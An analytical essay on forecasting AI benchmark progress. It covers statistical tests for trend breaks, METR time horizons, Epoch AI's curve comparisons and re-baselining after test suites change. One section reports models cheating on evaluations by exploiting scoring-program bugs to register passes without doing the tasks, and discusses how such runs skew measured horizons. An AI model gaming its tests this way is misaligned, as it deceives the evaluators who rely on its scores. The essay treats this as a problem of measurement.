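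The release date also mattered. Google's Minerva model, which raised the best MATH score from about 7% to 50%, came out on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the same forecast would have been slightly too optimistic and its tail probability would have looked reasonable, even though the forecasters would have understood AI progress no better.

A forecast that allowed for a much larger gain was also plausible, though nobody had entered one. When a benchmark is new and few teams have tried it, the first serious attempt can produce a very large gain. On LAMBADA, an older test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who gave a jump like that even a 10% chance would have had a far better logarithmic score on MATH than the crowd did.

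Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the second round. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, published in July 2022, describes a one-hour exercise with his research group. If scores on MATH had kept rising at their average pace since early 2021, including Minerva's jump, they would have reached 85% by June 2023. He assumed that progress would be 60% as fast, which gave 71%, and got about the same figure by adding up possible improvements to Minerva. He also allowed a 12% chance of no significant progress. He then adjusted slightly towards the crowd forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave a median of 73%. His median for MMLU was 82%.

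The actual scores were 69.6% and 86.4%. Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that these fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions, and that the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. The MMLU result again fell far outside the Hypermind forecasters' range. Their median in July 2022 had been 72.5%, and Steinhardt had pointed out at the time that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%.

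On MATH, however, Steinhardt judged that Hypermind had beaten him, because its distribution was narrower and still contained the result. He nevertheless ranked Hypermind last overall. Both judgments follow the logic of the logarithmic score, under which a modest gain from a narrower distribution on one question doesn't make up for a disastrous miss on the other.

The improvement from one round to the next is encouraging, but it rests on two results, as Steinhardt noted. A forecaster whose 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time has an 81% chance of getting both right. One whose ranges contain it only 60% of the time has a 36% chance. The Bayes factor in favour of good calibration is therefore a little over 2 to 1.

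Generalist forecasters with strong track records did worse in a separate tournament that year. Early on, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, and it did so a year early. Steinhardt attributed this to their missing Minerva, perhaps because some had run out of time. One reader asked whether Hypermind's second failure had a similar cause, with the crowd's forecast including old entries that nobody had updated.

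## Telling a single jump from a faster trend

A forecaster who has measured a surprise and believes it is real still has to decide whether progress has sped up or only jumped ahead once. Suppose the best ECI score has been rising by 8 points a year, the record is 130, and a new model then scores 138.

Companies release models at intervals, so even steady progress shows up as jumps. If the old record is a year old, the trend already implied a score of 138. But if it is only six months old, the trend implied 134 and the model is 4 points ahead. This could be a level shift, a one-off jump after which progress continues at the old rate. It could also be a slope change, a lasting change in the rate of progress. At 15 points a year, six months would have brought the record to 137.5, so a slope change could explain a score of 138.

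| Pattern | Age of the old record | Two-year forecast before the release | Two-year forecast after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump the trend already implied | 12 months | 154 | 154 |
| Level shift | 6 months | 150 | 154 |
| Slope change | 6 months | 150 | 168 |

The extra 4 points could also be luck, in which case the forecast should stay at 150. So the same score supports forecasts of 150, 154 and 168, and the gap between the last two is almost two years of progress at the old rate.

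A change can combine a single jump with a faster trend. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. In the data that Epoch AI collected in September 2026, the trend line for record-setting reasoning models starts that day at 137.3, when the line for other models is at 132.6. The reasoning line rises by 14.2 points a year and the other by 6.4. Extended to 3 September 2026, the two lines are 20 points apart. The original jump accounts for less than 5 of those points and the steeper slope for about 15. A forecaster who noticed the jump but missed the steeper slope would have expected a record of about 150 in September 2026, a score that GPT-5 had reached thirteen months earlier.

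### A break at a known date

The standard test for a change at a known date comes from the economist Gregory Chow, who published it in 1960. The forecaster fits one line to all the data and adds up the squared misses. She then splits the data at the date, fits a separate line to each part, and adds up the squared misses again. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

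$$F = \frac{(R_1 - R_2)/k}{R_2/(n-2k)}$$

Here R₁ is the total for the single line, R₂ is the total for the two lines together, n is the number of models, and k is the number of coefficients per line (2 for a straight line).

Epoch AI's September data contain 18 models that set a new record on release, from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. Five came out before 12 September 2024 and thirteen on or after that date. The squared errors total 167 for the single line and 19 for the two lines. This gives an F of about 53, well above the 5% threshold of 3.7, so the test rejects the single line.

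A high F shows only that the two lines differ, so the forecaster still has to compare their slopes. The slope is 2.3 points a year before the break and 14.2 after it, a difference of about nine standard errors. But I wouldn't trust the 2.3, because it comes from five models, and the earliest, GPT-4, was so strong for its time that it flattens the line. Epoch AI got about 6 by including later non-reasoning models, and an earlier analysis that went back to 2021 got about 8.

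The Chow test needs at least a few models on each side of the date, so forecasters can't use it on release day. Lowering the threshold lets it detect a change with fewer models but causes more false alarms. The test also needs a date chosen independently of the scores. If a forecaster picks September 2024 because the graph bends there, the test will overstate the evidence for a change.

### A break at an unknown date

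Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's 1998 method estimates the number of breaks and their dates. The forecaster sets a minimum segment length, often 15% of the data, then fits a line to every permitted stretch and records the sum of its squared errors. To place one break, she adds the sums for the stretches before and after each candidate date and picks the date with the lowest total. For several breaks, an algorithm combines the recorded sums to find the best set of dates. She then tests one break against none, two against one, and so on, and stops when another break no longer improves the fit enough.

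Among many candidate dates, one will usually look like a break by chance, so this test needs a higher threshold. With large samples and two coefficients free to change, the 5% threshold for F rises from about 3 to nearly 6. A real change therefore has to be bigger or older before the test finds it. The minimum segment length also delays detection. With four years of evenly spaced data, a 15% minimum prevents the test from finding a break in the last seven months, which is usually the period a forecaster is worried about.

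Epoch AI used a simpler search on data up to December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates, fitted a line with one bend at each, and chose the date with the smallest squared error. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, but resampling the data gave a 90% interval of March 2023 to August 2024. The interval for the speed-up was also wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

The interval ends in August, before the release of o1-preview, but reasoning models could still be the cause because Epoch AI required the two lines to meet at the break, which left no room for a level shift. If progress jumped in September 2024 and then ran faster, a fitted line that can bend but not jump has to turn upwards early to reach the new level in time. In the September 2026 data, the reasoning and non-reasoning lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning models. A jump in the autumn of 2024 would therefore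 have produced roughly a bend in the spring of that year.

### Monitoring releases one at a time

The Chow and Bai–Perron tests look back over a finished set of data. A forecaster who wants to know as soon as possible can use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for factory inspection. She needs a fixed forecast and its standard error. After each release she divides the miss by the standard error to get z and updates a running total:

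$$S_i = \max(0,\ S_{i-1} + z_i - k)$$

The allowance k, usually 0.5, keeps small misses from accumulating, and the total never falls below zero. The forecaster raises the alarm when the total passes a threshold h. The table shows the average result when a record-setting model appears every two months, the old trend is 8 points a year and the error is 2 points. The level shift is 4 points, and the slope change raises the trend to 15 points a year.

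| Release after the change | Level shift: miss (z) | Level shift: total | Slope change: miss (z) | Slope change: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 2.9 | 6.3 |

With a threshold of 4, the alarm comes at the third release after a level shift and at the fifth after a slope change. If nothing has changed and the misses are independent and normally distributed, a false alarm comes about once in 340 releases. Raising the threshold to 5 makes that about once in 930, but delays the alarm for the level shift by one release. The alarm doesn't distinguish between the two patterns, so the forecaster has to look at the misses, which stay the same size after a level shift and keep growing after a slope change. They also keep growing if her original slope was slightly wrong,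 in which case the alarm is correct that the forecast is off, but the trend hasn't changed.

Bayesian online changepoint detection, which Ryan Adams and David MacKay described in 2007, gives the probability of a change instead of an alarm. The forecaster lists the possible numbers of releases since the last change and assigns each a probability. She also chooses a hazard rate, the chance of a change at any given release. When a score arrives, she updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, judging each possibility only by the data since that supposed change. She then moves a fraction of the total probability, equal to the hazard rate, to the possibility that a change has just happened. Her forecast is the average of the forecasts under each possibility, weighted by their probabilities.

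The hazard rate controls how quickly this method reacts. A single miss of 2 standard errors has a Bayes factor of at most 7.4, so it can raise the probability that something has changed to at most 28% with a hazard rate of 5%, or 65% with a rate of 20%. The forecaster also has to say beforehand what slopes she would expect after a change. With only two or three releases since the supposed break, those expectations largely determine the answer.

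### How long a change takes to show

Much of the detection delay, the time between a real change and the moment the data can show it, follows from simple arithmetic. If the slope rises from 8 to 15 points a year, the gap between the old forecast and reality grows by 7 points a year. With an error of 2 points, a gap of two standard errors is 4 points, which takes

$$\frac{2 \times 2}{15 - 8} = \frac{4}{7}\ \text{of a year}$$

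or about seven months. A stricter threshold takes longer. With six record-setting models a year, the trade-off looks like this.

| Threshold | Delay | Chance of a false alarm per release | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard error | 3 months | 16% | 1 year |
| 2 standard errors | 7 months | 2.3% | 7 years |
| 3 standard errors | 10 months | 0.13% | over 100 years |

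Seven months is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the old trend exactly and that the new trend starts from it. If there may also have been a level shift, she has to estimate the new slope from the new models alone. With a model every two months, her estimate doesn't differ from 8 by two standard errors until the sixth model, ten months after the first.

Detection can look faster in simulations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, generated artificial benchmark scores in which progress suddenly doubled in speed. Its method fits a line with one break and reports an acceleration if the slope more than doubles after the break. With moderate noise, it found the change within two to three months. But on artificial data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on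 the noise and the length of the data. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a report of one would raise a 20% belief that progress had accelerated only to about 40%. The paper sensibly recommends using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

Noise had the largest effect on detection time in these simulations. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long, while an eightfold acceleration took only slightly less time to detect than a twofold one.

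Applied to real scores, the same method put the break in April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on the paper's own scale. That increase, a factor of 1.95, was just below the method's threshold of 2 for flagging a change. The paper dates from December 2025 and seems to be the earliest publication of the ECI break. It came about twenty months after the estimated date of the break, almost three times the theoretical delay.

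The data had probably been good enough to detect the change for some time. A CUSUM measured against Epoch AI's non-reasoning line, with a 2-point error and a threshold of 4, would have raised an alarm at the full version of o1 in December 2024. Epoch AI fitted that line partly to models released later, so this result benefits from hindsight. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also found that a straight line extended from the start of September 2024 only slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Still, most of the twenty-month delay was probably because the scale didn't exist yet. METR had its own measure, the time horizon, and its March 2025 paper already reported that the doubling time might have fallen from seven months to four in 2024.

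### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

A test for a break compares one line with two, but progress might also speed up gradually. The most thorough comparison so far is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It used four metrics:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index that combines several benchmarks, from MATH to FrontierMath
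- an index from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code with five attempts and no outside tools

It fitted eight curves to each metric, where t is the time in years since the metric's first observation.

| Curve | Formula | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | a separate line for each type of model | Level shift and slope change both possible |
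| Piecewise linear | one line, or two if the data justify a break | Rate may change once |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rate rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Acceleration of adjustable strength |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rate grows in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at the date t₀ |

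The time horizon is already on a logarithmic scale, so for that metric a straight line means steady exponential growth.

A curve with more adjustable numbers will usually fit past data better, so Epoch AI compared the curves on data that hadn't been used to fit them. It used a method called expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to only the earliest models, at least four or five of them, then predicted the later scores and recorded the errors. Then it added one more model and repeated the process. Epoch AI had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly on their errors over the next six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, for example by using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases of three large companies, and the broad conclusions held in all four.

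The evidence against a single straight line was strong on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models did best across these three measures. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. A single straight line did best on WeirdML V2, which showed no sign of acceleration.

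This is better evidence than a search for a bend, because the curves were tested on data they weren't fitted to. But cross-validation can't fully protect against hindsight in the choice of curves. By 2026 it was widely known that reasoning models had mattered, but a forecaster in mid-2024 could hardly have included the reasoning split among her candidates. Errors over six months are also weak evidence of which curve will be right in two years.

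### How general the acceleration is

The three metrics that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, so the fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from those that succeed. Epoch AI notes that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. It suggests that WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration because companies hadn't trained their models for such restricted conditions. The comparison could also easily have missed a change, because this benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

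Another objection is that the acceleration comes from the measurements. Many new benchmarks appeared around 2024, and they tested the multi-step problems that reasoning models are good at. If these tests separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than older tests did, steady progress could look faster once the new tests dominate the index. The ECI formula is meant to correct for this by estimating how sharply each benchmark separates models, but the correction depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. METR's time horizon has a similar weakness, since its short tasks and its longer ones come from different collections, and the leading models were moving from the short tasks to the longer ones at about that time.

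If this is right, the ECI and the time horizon share the same fault, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark with a fixed design, and its results follow a straight line. Both this objection and the training explanation predict that, so it doesn't favour either one. I think the artefact could plausibly account for part of the speed-up, but nobody has shown that it accounts for a doubling.

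The data are also thin. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 models it had used to search for a bend, a straight line scored better than a bent one in about a tenth to a fifth of cases, depending on the criterion. The early scores, which determine the slope before the bend, are the least reliable. Epoch AI warns against relying on ECI estimates from before 2023, and the 90% interval for GPT-3.5 is 18 points wide.

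### Curves that agree now and diverge later

Several accelerating curves did almost as well as the reasoning split in Epoch AI's comparison, so the comparison didn't establish a growth rate. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's task results, fitted four shapes to models' ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but in long forecasts they gave very different average dates for the 50% time horizon.

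| Curve | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The reanalysis uses a 125-year horizon as a possible threshold for the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder. The straight-line and quadratic forecasts differ by ten months for the one-month horizon and by more than two and a half years for the 125-year horizon. The reanalysis also fits a curve that becomes infinite at a particular date, but the data barely changed the initial guess about that date.

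The reanalysis didn't include a line with a break, partly because it relied mainly on newer data and partly because the computation is slow. A commenter involved in METR's work replied that data going back to 2019 would count against some of the curves, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best. With all the older models included, however, the fits were still about equally good, and a kink appeared that none of the smooth curves fit well.

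METR (2026) accepts that the time horizon will probably accelerate eventually, since there is a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon. But there is little data on how strong that acceleration will be, and METR notes that the AI Futures Project's model is highly sensitive to it. A forecaster who picks one curve because it fits slightly better therefore leaves out most of her uncertainty. She would do better to give each curve some probability, which widens her forecast range for later years but barely changes it for the next six months.

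### The dispute over METR's 2024 trend

Forecasters also disagree about what changed in METR's trend and when. Epoch AI looked for a bend in the trend, dated it to October 2024, a month after o1-preview, and estimated the acceleration at 40%. Others have dated it to the first months of 2024, which would mean it began before reasoning models existed. They can point to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model but had a 50% time horizon of 30 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for o1-preview.

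The comparison depends heavily on where we assume the old trend starts. The table starts at GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023 and applies the old rate, doubling every seven months. The measured values come from Epoch AI's copy of METR's early data.

| Model | Release | Old rate from GPT-4 (minutes) | Measured (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 24 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 36 | 30 |
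| o1 | December 2024 | 44 | 39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 55 | 56 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 64 | 91 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 93 | 137 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 132 | 289 |

On this view, the gains of 2024 were jumps that the old trend had already implied. The leading models had fallen behind that trend after GPT-4 and were catching up. They pulled clearly ahead of it only in the spring of 2025, when reasoning models were already well established. But GPT-4 was itself ahead of the longer trend. Extending the old rate from GPT-2 in 2019 gives a horizon of about 2 minutes in March 2023, and the 2024 models were ahead of that trend too. GPT-2's horizon is only a few seconds and very uncertain, so I wouldn't put much weight on a break date from either starting point.

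Even a precise date wouldn't show the cause. Around the same time, companies began to use more computing power when models answer questions, rely more on reinforcement learning, and train models to produce long chains of reasoning. Epoch AI treats its division into reasoning and non-reasoning models as a rough label for all three changes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have benefited from reinforcement learning without being a reasoning model, which would explain why it kept up with o1-preview.

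The cause of a faster trend affects how long it will last. matheus popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argued that the acceleration may be temporary because companies were scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point and can't keep that up for long. Suppose, with invented figures, that reinforcement learning used 1% as much computing power as the rest of training in 2024, and that this percentage grew tenfold each year. By 2026 it would use as much as the rest of training, and from then on it could grow little faster than the total budget. The slope would then fall back, and the apparent slope change would turn out to be a level shift spread over two years.

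He also pointed out that the faster ECI trend began at least 18 months before AI tools were, in his judgment, helping researchers much with coding. AI speeding up its own development is therefore a poor explanation for the 2024 break. The doubling that METR reported at Anthropic in November 2026 would have to be a further acceleration with a different cause.

GPT-6 Astra was still on the faster trend in September 2026. But a slowdown would also take time to detect. By the same delay calculation, if the rate had fallen from 15 points a year to 8 that summer, the gap would not have reached two standard errors until early 2027.

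## Checking that the measurement still works

The tests for a jump or a faster trend take the scores at face value. A forecaster who relies on them is making a short argument: the new score is higher than she expected, a higher score means greater capability, and so the model is more capable than she expected. The middle step holds only if the measure works the same way before and after the release. One way to write a score is

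$$\text{score} = g(\text{capability}) + \text{noise}$$

Here g is everything that turns capability into a score: the tasks, the scoring rule, the software around the model and the statistical analysis. A change in g can change the score even when capability stays the same. Capability can also grow a lot without changing the score if g is flat.

### Scores at the ceiling

In May 2026, METR put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's collection were that long. METR cautioned that measurements at this level are noisy, a caveat reported in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!).

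A little arithmetic shows why the interval is so wide. If we set the steepness β in METR's curve to 1, the chance of success on a task of length t becomes

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{h}{h+t}$$

where h is the 50% horizon. This makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon, or 4 hours for Mythos Preview, which is about what METR's 80% chart shows. The formula then gives the number of passes to expect on five 16-hour tasks.

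| True 50% horizon | Chance of success on a 16-hour task | Expected passes out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 35% | 1.7 |
| 16 hours | 50% | 2.5 |
| 55 hours | 77% | 3.9 |
| 270 hours | 94% | 4.7 |
| 1,000 hours | 98% | 4.9 |

The whole interval for Mythos Preview corresponds to about two extra passes on five tasks. Horizons of 270 and 1,000 hours would produce almost the same results. METR's actual fit also uses the shorter tasks, but these add little information because a strong model passes nearly all of them.

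*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, already ran from 5 to 66 hours. More long tasks would narrow these ranges, but they are expensive. Timing two people on each of forty 40-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work, and some of those people will fail.

The AI critic Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that talk of a broken chart was overdone, because success half the time is a low bar and the same tasks left plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. A stricter standard does stay measurable for longer. By the formula above, the 80% horizon reaches 16 hours when the 50% horizon reaches 64. That is two doublings after the 50% horizon reached 16 hours, or eight months if horizons double every four months. But a standard as strict as 99% would make the horizon depend on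 whether one task in a hundred is faulty, and METR had just removed or changed a far larger share of its tasks.

A forecaster can still use a reading of "at least 16 hours" if she treats it as a lower bound. The Bayes factor then compares the probabilities that two forecasts gave to everything above the bound:

$$B = \frac{P_1(X \ge 16)}{P_0(X \ge 16)} \le \frac{1}{P_0(X \ge 16)}$$

Suppose a slow forecast had a median of 8 hours, a fast one had a median of 16, and both had a standard deviation of one doubling. If the measured result is "at least 16 hours", the slow forecast gave it a probability of 16% and the fast one 50%, so the Bayes factor is about 3 in favor of the fast forecast. Even a forecast that was certain of this result would have a Bayes factor of only about 6 over the slow one, however good the model really was. A ceiling on the measurement therefore limits how much a release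 can change a forecast, and an exceptional model can justify the same update as a merely good one.

### How to count a run in which the model cheated

In June METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. A model cheats when it gets the scoring program to register a pass without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a bug in that program. Counting such runs as failures gives the lowest figure and counting them as successes gives the highest. METR didn't consider any of these estimates robust.

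If Sol had worked honestly, each run in which it cheated would have either succeeded or failed, so the lowest and highest figures are rough bounds on its honest horizon. They are more than four doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. The ceiling makes the disagreement worse, because on 16-hour tasks the formula above gives a success rate of 41% for a horizon of 11.3 hours and 94% for a horizon of 270 hours, a difference of only two or three passes in five attempts.

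Using one rule for every model prevents anyone from choosing the rule after seeing the score, but it doesn't keep the measure constant if models start to cheat more. Suppose a new model cheats on a random 30% of its runs and METR counts those as failures. The model then passes half its runs only on tasks where it would have succeeded 71% of the time without cheating. By the same formula, this happens at 40% of its true horizon. The measured horizon would be too low by more than a factor of two, and a forecaster might conclude that the trend had slowed. Publishing the rate of cheating next to the score therefore helps. The forecaster can go ahead with a new forecast if the case for it holds under the strictest rule. If it holds only under the most generous one, the apparent change mostly reflects how the runs were scored.

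### One model, two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which the player has to work out the rules, and people can solve all of them. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two scores for it, each from a different harness (the software that presents the task to the model and carries out its moves). The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task.

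In July the record was Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. On the Standard harness, which ARC Prize treats as the like-for-like comparison, the gain over the next six weeks was 32.5 points, which is very fast. A forecaster who compares 30.2% with 99.9% gets a gain of 70 points, but 37 of those points are the difference between two tests of the same model on the same day.

The right number depends on what she forecast. If the question was whether any AI system would solve ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026, the harness is part of the system and 99.9% is a fair answer. If she was extending a trend from earlier scores, only 62.7% is comparable with them. To find out how much of the difference comes from the harness alone, someone would have to run an older model under the new conditions. If Opus 5 also gained 37 points, the harness would be a general improvement that had been available all along. If it gained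 nothing, Astra's ability to use the harness would be new.

METR made a similar comparison when it moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a package from the UK AI Security Institute. METR (2026) ran five models on the same old tasks in both. OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes in Vivaria to 78 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Two models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored significantly higher in Vivaria, probably because its prompts and tools suited them better. On METR's newer tasks the difference almost disappeared, with o3 at 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. Testing in both allowed METR to establish that the software mattered much less than it did for Astra.

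### When the test itself changes

METR changed its tasks at the same time. Its new suite from January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks instead of 170. METR added 73, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because of confusing descriptions, tasks that were easy to cheat on or scoring errors. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated how long the rest would take.

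| Model | 50% horizon, old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimates for older models went down and those for newer models went up, which makes the trend steeper even though most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. METR describes the first change as 20% faster progress, but a doubling time about 20% shorter means a growth rate 26% higher.

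The new suite also had the benefit of lowering the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so it is now measuring a slightly different quantity, and it considers this an acceptable tradeoff. In March it made a correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Anyone who compared a February horizon with an April one without noticing the correction would have underestimated the progress in between.

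Errors in the answer key can change a measure even more. Epoch AI published a corrected version of its FrontierMath problems on 12 June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of them. Tier 4, the hardest part, went from 50 problems to 43. If a fifth of the recorded answers on a test are wrong, a perfect solver scores 80%. A forecaster who had put almost no probability on scores above 80% would look well calibrated until someone corrected the key.

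In September Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 set, compared with a best score of about 5% on the original set in July 2025. The correction can't explain most of that rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 answer key had been wrong, and the best model of July 2025 had solved every one of those problems, its corrected score would have been only about 47%. A rough bound like this is often enough to show whether a change in the test affects the conclusion.

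### Re-baselining a forecast

When the measure has changed, the old forecast and the new score can't be compared directly. Re-baselining fixes this by recomputing the old forecast on the new measure. The forecaster takes the new measure's scores for the models she knew about when she made the forecast, then applies her original method unchanged. The result is what she would have forecast if the new measure had already existed.

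Suppose that at the end of November 2025 she had forecast the 50% horizon a year ahead by starting at Claude Opus 4.5 and extending METR's trend since 2024. A year later she makes a new forecast for the same date and gets 150 hours. (That last figure is invented.)

| Forecast for November 2026 | Start | Doubling time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, old suite | 289 minutes | 108.9 days | 49 hours |
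| Original method, new suite | 320 minutes | 88.6 days | 93 hours |
| New forecast, with later models | | | 150 hours |

The change of suite nearly doubles her forecast before any new model comes into it, mainly through the steeper trend. Because horizons grow by multiplication, the revision is easiest to split on a logarithmic scale. In doublings,

$$\log_2\frac{150}{49} = \log_2\frac{93}{49} + \log_2\frac{150}{93}$$

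or 1.6 = 0.9 + 0.7. More than half of the revision comes from the instrument. If she reported only that her forecast had tripled, most readers would attribute all of it to new models. She should publish both parts, and if METR's March correction applies to her starting point she should recompute again. A start that is 20% lower brings the 93 hours down to 74, and less if the correction also lengthens the doubling time.

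Old horizons can't be reliably converted into new ones with a fixed factor, though that would be simpler, because among the seven models above the right factor is 0.43 for one version of GPT-4 and 1.55 for GPT-5. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons does better, with each doubling on the old suite corresponding to about 1.26 doublings on the new one. But it puts Opus 4.5 at about 440 minutes, when METR measured 320. Extrapolating from a converted value would carry that error into every later date.

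Refitting requires models with scores on both the old and new task suites. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the older ones. It had to keep the old values for models from before 2023, so the seven-month doubling time since 2019 combines results from both suites. A forecaster who expects her task suite to change should save the old tasks and results while they are still available.

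The sample of models can also change, even when the index doesn't. Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7 times on the company's own capability index. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR used the same index to estimate a speed-up of 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed the difference to its inclusion of unreleased models. A reader who took the two figures as successive measurements would mistake this difference for an acceleration.

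### METR's November update

By the autumn METR needed tests that could still separate the strongest models. It had already tried one with no maximum score, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record, then compared the cost of their gains with the cost of human work, which it estimated very roughly at $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the model and human work give equal returns. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

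This measure can register improvements of any size, but it relies on one heavily optimised task and an uncertain estimate of human costs. In September, METR (2026) used a constrained version of the speedrun as one of five tasks to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before release. Another task tested how well the model reasons about conceptual arguments.

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented METR's results for public models on work relevant to AI research. They still rated tasks by how long they take a person, but added open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. Progress continued exponentially on part of this work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported much weaker results on tasks that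 call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers scored the designs and found none useful. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

These judgment tasks address the old complaint that a computer can check nearly every task in the time horizon, so progress there may not carry over to work like choosing a research direction. METR gave a similar warning about its Anthropic finding, saying that the index covers easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real gains.

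But a result of zero has the same defect as a perfect score. A model that nearly produces a useful evaluation and one that is far from producing one both get zero, so the measure can't show progress until the first success. If METR's staff had judged 30 designs and rejected them all, the true success rate could still be as high as 10%. The first useful design will look like a sudden jump, and a forecaster should hesitate before treating it as one.

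Longer tasks also make the results depend more on the human times. METR had treated the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published nine days after the update, allowed for failed attempts, for averages based on very few people, and for tasks where METR had only an estimate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Allowing for people who failed raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between individuals would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

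If every recorded human time is too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor, and the slope on a logarithmic scale doesn't change. Forecasts of the growth rate are therefore fairly safe, but the error would shift forecasts of when a model will reach a particular horizon. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the date by about five months if the horizon doubles every four months.

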